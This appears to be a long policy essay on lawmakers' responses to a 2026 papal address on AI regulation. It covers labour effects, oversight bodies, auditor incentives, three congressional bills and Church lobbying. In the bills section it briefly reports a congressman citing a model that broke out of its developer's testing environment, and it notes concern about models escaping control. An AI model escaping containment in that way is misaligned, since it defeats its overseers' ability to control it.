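Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. Hourly compensation rose by 0.7% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Wages alone fell behind inflation. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that hourly wages had risen by 3% in a year, while inflation was 3.7%. Rainey's comparison is more relevant to many households because compensation also includes bonuses and employers' payments for benefits, and families cannot buy groceries with the benefit payments.

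AI can't explain most of the decline. The labour share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), and weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of dominant firms might all help explain the earlier fall. The current AI boom could also lower the share by raising chipmakers' profits, without weakening workers' bargaining power. The figures show that families who live on wages are getting a smaller part of what the economy produces, but they are poor evidence of how AI affects bargaining.

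### Delayed marriage and children

None of these AI studies tracked marriages or births, so the case that AI could affect them depends on evidence from earlier economic shocks. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when Chinese imports reduced young American men's employment and earnings relative to women's, fewer people married and fewer had children.

Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found more divorce and cohabitation in American regions that had adopted more industrial robots. Births within marriage fell, but births outside it rose, so the overall birth rate stayed about the same. The number of marriages also fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

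Both studies concern shocks that hit men's work hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are on average more exposed to AI, so it could affect marriage differently. If AI made both partners' incomes less certain, couples might delay having children because they could not afford them, or move in together sooner to share the rent. Leo's general claim that insecurity harms families is well supported, but predicting that AI will reduce marriage would go beyond the evidence.

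### What lawmakers could do

Retraining is the measure closest to the encyclical, and some programmes work. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed American schemes that train people for jobs in a particular industry, and found that participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. These schemes can cost from several thousand dollars to over $20,000 per person. Many select their applicants carefully, so a national programme might do worse. A course could also teach the wrong thing. If AI is best at textbook knowledge, as the payroll data suggest, the Ohio accountant needs practice alongside experienced people more than another certificate. Subsidised apprenticeships would provide that practice, although the government would pay for some trainees whom firms would have hired anyway.

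Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the drop in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and paid for itself. A similar scheme for AI would suit a 52-year-old insurance clerk with a mortgage and teenage children. But it would do nothing for people who never got a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Officials would also have to decide whether AI had caused each job loss, unless the scheme covered all job losses, which would cost much more.

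Child benefits avoid that problem because parents receive them whatever the cause of their insecurity. In 2021 the United States temporarily raised its child tax credit to as much as $3,600 per child, at an extra cost of roughly $100 billion. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such benefits, was 5.2% that year and 12.4% the next, after the increase had expired. Opponents object to the cost, and some economists predicted that a permanent version would lead many parents to stop working. The payments also start only once a couple has a child, so they may not help those who can't afford to start a family.

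Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services rather than prioritize cash, according to Irwin and Brown. He reasons that workers with several offers can demand better conditions. This fits the Catholic view that work has value beyond its wage. But Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, believes the economy is already at or near full employment with a shrinking workforce. If he is right, new public jobs in late 2026 might mostly take staff from existing employers. They would be more useful if Congress aimed them at young people who are struggling to start their careers.

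Limits on algorithmic management cost the public little. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive wouldn't help a shelf-stacker, who doesn't work through an app. A law like Seattle's would help him by making his employer pay extra for late schedule changes.

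Employers reply that they can't predict a rush of customers two weeks ahead, and that such a law may lead them to hire fewer people or offer fewer hours. Some workers also like picking up shifts at short notice, so a good law would let them volunteer for extra hours without penalizing the employer. The employers' fear may be exaggerated. When researchers helped some Gap clothing stores in San Francisco and Chicago offer steadier shifts, sales rose by a median of 7%, apparently because experienced staff were there when customers came.

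## Can laws protect rights and democratic institutions without hindering innovation?

A rule that guides a company will sometimes delay or stop a product, so legislators can't literally follow the first half of Leo XIV's phrase "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely." A more workable reading is that laws should prevent the harms Leo named while hindering useful technology as little as possible.

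Independent oversight matters most of the four means Leo took from paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, because the others depend on it. A legal framework has little effect if nobody can check whether companies obey it. Education can help users protect themselves against some problems, such as a chatbot that invents its sources, and the University of Helsinki's free online course on AI has attracted more than a million people. But even well-informed users see only what appears on their own screens.

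### Algorithms that decide who is seen

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and asked for the same audience for each. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. Its software had predicted who would respond to each ad and favoured those people. A woman who wanted to work in forestry couldn't object, because she had no way of knowing that she hadn't been shown the ad.

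A government has a better chance of finding out. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case against Facebook's owner, Meta, over similar patterns in housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system that narrowed the gap between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it, and an outside reviewer checked the results. The penalty was only $115,054, the most the housing law allowed, so the settlement's value lay in the new system and the checks. Meta kept selling housing ads, so the case is a fair example of guiding a technology without stopping it.

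### Platforms that shape public debate

In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts that drew many comments and reactions, as angry posts tend to do. A year later its researchers reported complaints from European political parties that the change was pushing them to attack their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The public learned of this in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied.

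The estimate was the party's own, and parties readily attack each other anyway. Still, a company's private decision about a ranking formula seems to have changed how politicians campaigned, and voters didn't know about it for three years. This case fits Leo's complaint about platforms that shape debate "without accountability."

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to make platforms accountable. The largest platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to elections and civic debate, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. American officials denounced the fine as an attack on American companies. The EU can withstand that dispute because X wants its 450 million residents as customers,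 but a country of ten million would find it harder.

### Dependence on richer countries

Small countries can also lose the technology altogether. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a major Indian oil refiner that is 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other online services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that no Indian or American law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. The EU had a serious reason for the sanctions, since oil revenue pays for Russia's war in Ukraine. But Indians had no vote on the European sanctions or on the American company's decision to act on them.

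In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic, because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Unlike Americans, the staff of a Nairobi clinic that had built its appointment system on Fable 5 could not vote against the government that made the decision.

Leo warned of dependence and asked for oversight in the same address, but he didn't say what to do when oversight increases dependence. An overseer needs the power to stop a dangerous model. If the overseer is in Washington, strengthening that power makes the model's users in other countries more dependent on American judgement. Congress could reduce the harm of a shutdown by requiring that users abroad get notice and time to move their data, except where the danger is immediate.

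Poorer countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A foreign government cannot switch these off, though for the same reason nobody can recall one that proves dangerous. Running a large model requires advanced chips, which only a few places can make. A group of African or Central American states could share a computing centre and negotiate with suppliers together, as small countries sometimes do when buying vaccines.

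### What would an independent overseer need?

Oversight has some support inside the industry. At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that it was necessary and acknowledged that commercial and geopolitical pressure on AI laboratories often conflicts with ethical restraint, according to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026). The harder question is what an overseer would have to be able to do. At a minimum, it would need:

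- the right to obtain internal documents and test results, and to examine models that a company uses itself but has not released;
- enough expert staff and computing power to run its own tests;
- the power to order changes, and to halt a model in an emergency, with a quick appeal to a court;
- penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company;
- secure funding and fixed terms of office, so that neither companies nor ministers can easily punish it for an unwelcome finding.

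Staffing affects both safety and innovation. An agency with too few experts will either approve models it hasn't understood or delay safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for tests run under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department. The requirement would work only if CAISI could keep up with every new release of a frontier model, the most advanced kind. The institute also considers liability for severe harm the hardest part to design, and thinks this liability would give the other duties consequences.

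Private firms could do the testing instead. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because he thinks fixed rules can't keep up with the technology (Capitol Releases). Such a market could grow faster than a government office. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough that government testing might be quicker and more independent.

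Companies that choose their own private testers may pick ones that will pass them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their plants went on to pollute less.

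American AI policy risks repeating the older Gujarati arrangement. In late 2026 the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, 2026), so how auditors are paid deserves more attention than it usually gets. A legislature could collect a fee from every developer and let a public body assign the auditors.

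A government overseer can have a conflict of interest too. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American industry and exports. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974, largely because those tasks conflicted. The Commerce Department also might not reliably protect democratic institutions, because the president can fire its secretary and could ask it to go easy on a friendly company.

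### Who decides on an AI's values?

Leo wants "no single ideology or interest" to dictate AI's values. That is harder to put into law than a safety test, because the authority that enforces neutrality has to decide what counts as neutral.

China is the clearest example of what Leo was warning against. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the state prescribes an ideology directly. In the United States, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. An important difference is that the American order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But a company may not want to maintain two versions of its product, and a later president could define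 neutrality in the opposite way.

The same objection might apply to Leo's own test for AI's ethical frameworks, "shared standards of social justice". Many people on the political right regard social justice as a left-wing cause, although Catholics used the term before the modern left adopted it. Leo didn't say who should decide which standards are shared.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried one way of holding the open debate in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model to follow the results. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic had, which suggests that consulting them made a difference. But Anthropic was free to ignore the result, and a group of Americans can't represent people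 in other countries.

A modest law could require developers to publish the principles they train a model to follow, let outsiders test whether it follows them, and forbid governments from prescribing a chatbot's political opinions. Competition would then add some protection, because users who dislike one model's values could choose another. It would protect schoolchildren and employees less, because they have to use whatever their school or firm has bought.

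### Which level of government should decide?

Leo left open which level of government should do what. Subsidiarity, one of his five principles, favours the lowest level that can do a task well.

The EU's AI Act divides supervision roughly as that principle suggests. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, since testing one takes scarce experts and it would make little sense for all 27 member states to repeat the work. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as a bank's loan software, because they know the local banks and can answer complaints in the local language. The Act generally stops member states from adding restrictions, but lets them give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

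This division works only if the lower level has the means to do its part. The EU said it postponed its rules on high-risk systems partly because some national authorities weren't ready. Catholic teaching expects the higher level to help in that situation, for instance by lending experts, before it takes the task away.

In the United States, legislators are still arguing about who should have the power to regulate AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the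 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters argued that one national standard would reduce fragmentation and help innovation (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). Industry, civil society and labour groups all had reasons to oppose the draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

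In July the two sponsors introduced a rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state law only on catastrophic risks and leave child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. That change won over Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticised the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, still objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to set up.

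Subsidiarity supports that criticism even if one ultimately wants national rules. A higher authority may take over a task that it can do better, but the July text would have put the federal government in charge before it could do the job at all. A fairer arrangement would have kept the state laws in force until the federal system was running.

States can overreach as well. A developer will probably build one product to satisfy the strictest state, so California voters may set the rules for Alabama. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world. That influence is a reason for a federal minimum, which would at least give Alabamians some say. It is a weaker reason to forbid stricter state laws, especially on how schools, police or hospitals within a state use AI.

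### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but by September none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month a coalition wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, has signatories as different as Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage.

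Three bills under consideration in early December would meet at least part of that request. Hashim and colleagues find that the bills share a basic structure, in which a new Commerce Department regulator sets up tests for advanced AI and the government can block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
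| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

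All three bills would supply a legal framework and some form of oversight, so any of their sponsors could quote Leo's sentence from paragraph 106. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on oversight. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its evaluators would not need to please the companies, but they would answer to the Commerce Department, which raises the conflict of interest described above.

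The SAFE AI Act is also closer to the encyclical than to the August address. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Paragraph 107 of the encyclical, on slowing down, therefore supports these limits better than the address does.

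On other points, the bills' sponsors and the pope have different concerns. The sponsors worry mainly about dangerous models, including ones that escape their developers' control. In July, Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan). Leo's address covers invisible people, unaccountable platforms, overworked employees and dependent nations, but doesn't mention this danger. Tests of frontier models do little to address his concerns. For example, a company could use a model that passed every test in the SAFE AI Act to hide job ads from women.

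Leo also does not say whether the independent overseer should be a private verifier or a government inspector, or whether a company should need permission before releasing a model. These are the main questions that divide the bills. A Catholic who trusts the state less might prefer FRONTIER, while one who trusts companies less might prefer SAFE.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Any of the three bills that Congress doesn't pass before its new term begins in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

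### What does regulation cost?

People who think Leo's two aims conflict argue mainly that regulation delays useful products, that only big companies can afford to comply with it, and that it helps China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US government has opposed state rules on frontier AI partly because it fears that overregulation will discourage development. Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation well, so the best evidence comes from other technologies.

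The critics' strongest evidence comes from Europe's GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared presumably relied on data that people hadn't knowingly agreed to share, so their loss wasn't all bad. But some of the apps that were never built would very likely have been worth having.

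The law also seems to have helped the largest supplier, since website owners who are worried about a new law tend to keep the supplier with the most lawyers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology companies for services such as advertising and analytics. The market for those services had become 17% more concentrated, and Google had gained ground on its rivals.

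The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the bills in Congress concern the most advanced models. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER scaled its duties to the developer's size. Thresholds like these should protect a start-up that builds an AI tutor, but they do less for one that hopes to become the sixth frontier laboratory, because it would take on the full duties just as it began to compete with the leaders.

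Large companies can also gain from regulation by helping to write it. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. This supports the suspicion that leading firms want rules that suit them. But small firms wouldn't necessarily be better off with no rules, since a weak law of this kind would also leave the leading firms in charge. Legislators can publish the drafts that companies send them, and ask small developers and outside researchers what is missing.

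The argument about China depends on what a law restricts. The Chinese government also regulates its companies, and requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. An American rule that added a few weeks of testing before release would therefore put American companies at little disadvantage, and better security would make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Houchin argued that guardrails and innovation are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

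That reply is a weaker defense of SAFE's limits on the pace of development. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the American lead would shrink, and the government might give up some military advantage. Supporters would have to show that moving too fast was more dangerous than losing some of that lead or advantage, or that China would accept similar limits. Leo didn't discuss the race between the two countries. He judges technology by whether it serves everyone, so a national lead can't settle the question for him. But an American legislator could reasonably fear that the most powerful AI would belong to a government that prescribes the AI's values.

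Regulation can encourage innovation too, mainly by making new products easier to trust. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which selected young companies test products on real customers under its supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that had not entered. Part of the difference may come from the regulator picking promising firms, but investors also seem to value knowing that a product is likely to be legal. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide similar sandboxes for AI.

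The closest comparison to the approval that MONITOR would require is in medicine. Ariel Dora Stern studied high-risk medical devices in the United States and found that the first device of a new kind spent about seven months longer in review than later ones. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the regulator published clear guidelines. Small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by publishing its tests before developers had to pass them.

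An AI regulator could also hire enough people. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its decisions. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%, in the eight years after the change. That rise may have been chance, but it is a reason to let an AI regulator extend a deadline when its tests turn up something it doesn't understand.

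## How did lawmakers respond?

No legislator who heard Leo XIV's August address appears to have commented on it publicly under their own name, although a remark on local radio or in a parish newsletter could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Politicians who weren't there have said more about the pope and AI, but mostly in response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, which came out three months before the address.

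### The people in the room

Even the attendees are hard to identify. The Vatican's audience list for the day, *Le Udienze* (2026), names each cardinal Leo received that morning but lists the ICLN only as a group. Pulse Uganda's *Uganda MPs in Rome for AI regulation talks* identifies one participant. It reports that Thomas Tayebwa, the deputy speaker of Uganda's parliament, led a delegation to the meeting. The Ugandans took part in discussions about regulating new technologies without blocking innovation. The article doesn't quote any of them, so it doesn't show what they thought.

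The Pulse Uganda article shows what Ugandan voters could read about the speech, and its paraphrase is tougher on companies than the original. Leo asked for laws that make the use of emerging technologies transparent, but the article said he urged governments to demand transparency "from companies". Leo didn't want any "single ideology or interest" to dictate an AI system's values, and the article changed this to a "commercial interest". The changes are small and fairly natural, but a Ugandan MP who relied on the article would think the pope had singled out business.

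In Uganda the state is at least as great a worry. The government shut down the internet nationwide around the January 2021 presidential election. An AI regulator that answered to the same ministers could enforce every rule on Leo's list against foreign companies and still leave the opposition unable to post a video. Uganda's 2019 data protection law already lets people object to important decisions made solely by machine. If Tayebwa wanted to act on the address, the most useful addition would probably be a regulator that ministers can't control.

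The participants' silence may be temporary. After the 2025 audience, the American congressman Tom Suozzi issued a statement within days, but the Nebraska state senators' recollections did not appear until the following year. Tony Sorrentino then told Catholic Voice that Leo's talk had been "really, really well received", and that lawmakers from other countries were "battling the same battles".

The Nebraskans' interviews also suggest that lawmakers may say little about policy after meeting the pope. The 2025 theme was political, but the three senators who spoke to the newspaper talked mostly about faith and family. Bob Andersen called the trip "the chance of a lifetime". For many participants, a meeting with the pope is mainly a religious and personal event, and that may be true even when he speaks about AI.

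The Nebraska Catholic Conference has since announced one of the three, Rita Sanders, as a speaker at a panel on AI in Omaha on 16 September 2026, with the local archbishop and a Jesuit priest (Venzor, 2026, *AI, school choice, big tech and more*). The announced topics included the encyclical and AI's effects on education and health care. It isn't clear whether Sanders went to the network's 2026 meeting, so her part in the panel is a response to the encyclical, and to an invitation from her bishops' lobbyists, more than to the address.

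### The House delegation and Ro Khanna's letters

Eight members of the US House of Representatives visited the Vatican on 12 August 2026, nine days before the address, according to Politico's *House lawmakers visit Vatican to discuss AI* (2026). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, co-led the delegation. His office's account of the trip, *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026), came out on 21 August, the day of the address, but refers only to the encyclical.

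The delegation was bipartisan, and AI was one of several items on the agenda for its trip, which also included Germany and Britain. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. At the Vatican, the members attended the pope's weekly general audience, where Khanna spoke with Leo about the encyclical. The delegation discussed religious freedom in China and the concentration of power with Daniel Pacho, an under-secretary in the Vatican's Secretariat of State. It also met an AI expert to discuss safety, data centres and distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. American companies have accused Chinese ones of using distillation to copy their models.

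Afterwards Khanna wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they intended to align their technology with the encyclical. In his public statement he said they should explain how they would prevent mass unemployment and keep technology "in the service of human beings". His question about jobs draws fairly on the encyclical's passages on work.

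Khanna, who is Hindu, also praised the pope for offering an ethical framework "more clearly than any other global leader", and summed it up as human dignity and equality. Dignity is the first of the five principles Leo gave the legislators in August, but equality isn't one of them. Equality is a reasonable inference from dignity, and the word a progressive Democrat would be most likely to choose, though a conservative could just as fairly have picked subsidiarity.

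As a member of the minority party, Khanna couldn't compel anyone to answer the letters, and a company can answer a general question about its values without committing to anything. Microsoft had signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, a Vatican-backed pledge to principles such as transparency, inclusion and responsibility, and an Anthropic co-founder had spoken at the encyclical's launch. Both companies could truthfully say that they agreed with much of what the pope wanted.

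Companies would find it harder to deflect a question that asked for a number. Khanna could have asked each company how many jobs it expected its customers to cut because of its products over the next two years, and whether it would publish the estimate. A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner would partly address this by requiring employers to report the jobs they lose to AI. The bill is closer than Khanna's letters to Leo's request for legal frameworks. Still, letters can be a first step, since vague answers would give Khanna material for a hearing or a bill of his own.

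Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, met Leo at the Vatican the same week and gave him a Chicago Cubs jersey with "Da Pope" on it. His office's account, *Krishnamoorthi Presents Pope Leo XIV With “Da Pope” Cubs Jersey* (2026), describes their conversation about baseball and doesn't mention AI.

Shortly before the elections of 3 November, more than 90 members of Congress from both parties asked the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to invite Leo to address the next Congress (Christian, 2026, *Over 90 US lawmakers call for Pope Leo to address next Congress*). This is weak evidence of support for his requests on AI, because Leo is popular and the first pope from the United States, and a politician can want to hear him without wanting any particular law. Pope Francis called for the worldwide abolition of the death penalty when he addressed Congress in September 2015, and members applauded, but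 the federal death penalty is still in force.

### Church lobbying in Washington, Minnesota and Brussels

The Church's own efforts to present the encyclical to lawmakers account for much of what looks like their response to it. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June, eight days after the encyclical's launch, about what the document meant for AI policy. The conference represents the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order that runs many American universities and schools. Its letter shows that Catholic organisations moved quickly to turn the encyclical into policy advice, but it doesn't show whether Congress was interested.

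The most optimistic account is the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, from late June, which quotes no lawmakers. Its main source is Anthony Granado of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, who regularly meets politicians on the bishops' behalf. He said that everyone he talked to was "excited about Pope Leo" and that many people were listening. He is well placed to know, but politicians are usually polite about the pope to a bishops' representative, and it is his job to make the Church sound influential.

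The same article includes better evidence from Minnesota, where Jason Adkins, who runs the state's Catholic conference, said legislative staff had asked for the conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical. Staff often write the first draft of a bill, but even a well-attended study group might not lead to changes in any bill.

The bills that the article discusses mostly predate the encyclical:

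- The Kids Online Safety Act, which the US bishops consider a "good start", would require platforms to add safety features for minors and give parents more control. It had 76 co-sponsors in June 2026 but was stalled in the Senate. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, before Leo was pope.
- Hawley and Warner introduced their bill on reporting job losses in November 2025, six months before the encyclical.
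- Minnesota enacted a law requiring a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. A bill to stop minors using chatbots for recreation failed. The state's Catholic bishops supported both.

Minnesota's constitution required the legislature to end its 2026 regular session by 18 May, a week before Leo presented the encyclical. Legislators were therefore probably not responding to him when they passed the first bill or rejected the second. The bishops already wanted both laws, and the encyclical gives them a stronger authority to cite when they seek a chatbot law again.

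In a University of Pennsylvania study cited by the National Catholic Register, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A senator who called for stricter rules in June might have been responding to the pope, to voters, or to parents whose children had been harmed.

The Church's representatives ask for much more than Leo did in his address to the ICLN. Granado talked about "slowing down" AI, which Leo did not bring up in August. Joseph Meaney of the National Catholic Bioethics Center called weapons that select and kill people without human control "completely, ethically unacceptable". Adkins worried that health insurers would let software deny treatment on the basis of probabilities, without a person looking at the patient's condition. Lawmakers who hear from these advocates get the encyclical's fuller and more demanding programme, so it may matter less that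 the August address was brief.

The Church has had to make a different argument in Brussels, because the EU already has a general AI law. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, presented the encyclical's view of AI at what appears to have been a European Parliament event. Its speaker was Emmanuel Agius, a priest and professor who moderates COMECE's ethics commission. He stressed that technical regulation isn't enough on its own and needs a "robust understanding of human dignity" to guide it.

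In the encyclical, Leo had warned that ethics was not enough without law, whereas Agius warned that law was not enough without ethics. The two positions are compatible, and each suits its audience, but Agius's is riskier to take out of context because an MEP who wanted to weaken the AI Act could cite it as support.

EU lawmakers have delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, one of the parts that Leo's teaching most clearly supports. They gave practical reasons for the delay, and the pope hadn't set a date, so it would be unfair to say they rejected his advice. But there is no sign that it made them act faster.

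### The Trump administration's resistance

President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In the English text of his address, Leo had asked for "robust" legal frameworks. Trump may not have had the pope in mind, but the two clearly disagree about regulating AI.

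The administration's main arguments are competition with China and the burden of conflicting rules. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win the AI race, and that fifty sets of state rules were especially hard on start-ups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The point about start-ups is serious, because a company with six employees can't follow every state legislature the way Google can.

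Leo could accept part of this. He told the legislators not to hinder innovation, and nothing he said to them requires fifty separate laws. He and the administration disagree about what should replace the state laws. The start-up would be satisfied with either one strong national law or an order that blocks state laws without a national replacement, but the pope would be satisfied only with the national law.

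The administration has intervened more than Trump's language suggests. In June 2026, he signed an order asking AI companies to give the government access to certain models that might be a security risk. Granado saw the order as a turning point and said he understood there was an internal debate at the White House. That month the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to shut down two models. But these measures were about national security and do little for the children, workers and poorer countries that Leo talked about. They also leave decisions to the president's own officials, whereas Leo asked for independent oversight.

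Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, has a more complicated position, which he set out in 2025, before the encyclical. At an AI summit in Paris that February, he warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. In May, shortly after Leo's election, he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the American government wasn't equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and that he thought the Church was.

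Having the Church supply the morals while the government stays out of the way is generous to the Church, but it could leave the pope only able to preach, with nobody to make a company change a harmful product. Leo told the legislators that they needed a politics that does not abdicate its responsibility. Vance might reply that the government can take responsibility by building data centres, protecting workers through trade policy and prosecuting crimes under existing law. That would answer some of Leo's concerns, such as sexual deepfakes, where criminal law already applies, but it would do less for someone who never learns that an algorithm hid a job from her.

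Lawmakers who oppose strict rules also have financial backing. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

### What would show that the pope had changed a law?

A quotation from the pope in a bill or at a hearing would be easy to find but would be little evidence that he had influenced lawmakers, because American politicians have long quoted popes to support things they already wanted. Andy Kim and Jon Husted, for example, could add a line from the August address to the top of their bill on children's chatbots without changing any of its provisions.

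John Paul II had real influence on a politician in January 1999, when he visited St Louis and asked the governor of Missouri, Mel Carnahan, to spare Darrell Mease, a prisoner sentenced to death for three murders. Carnahan, a Baptist who supported the death penalty, commuted the sentence but went on allowing other executions. Almost nobody doubts that the pope changed his decision, because Carnahan acted against his own policy and said the pope's request was the reason.

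John Paul asked one man for a decision he could make alone, while Leo asked a group of legislators to pursue six broad aims. Similar evidence could still emerge for AI. A legislator might add a right to contest automated decisions to a bill that lacked one, and cite the encyclical as the reason. A Republican who defied the White House might also cite it, as might a Democrat with many technology donors who voted for a strict bill. The explanation would be more believable if the vote harmed the politician's own interests.

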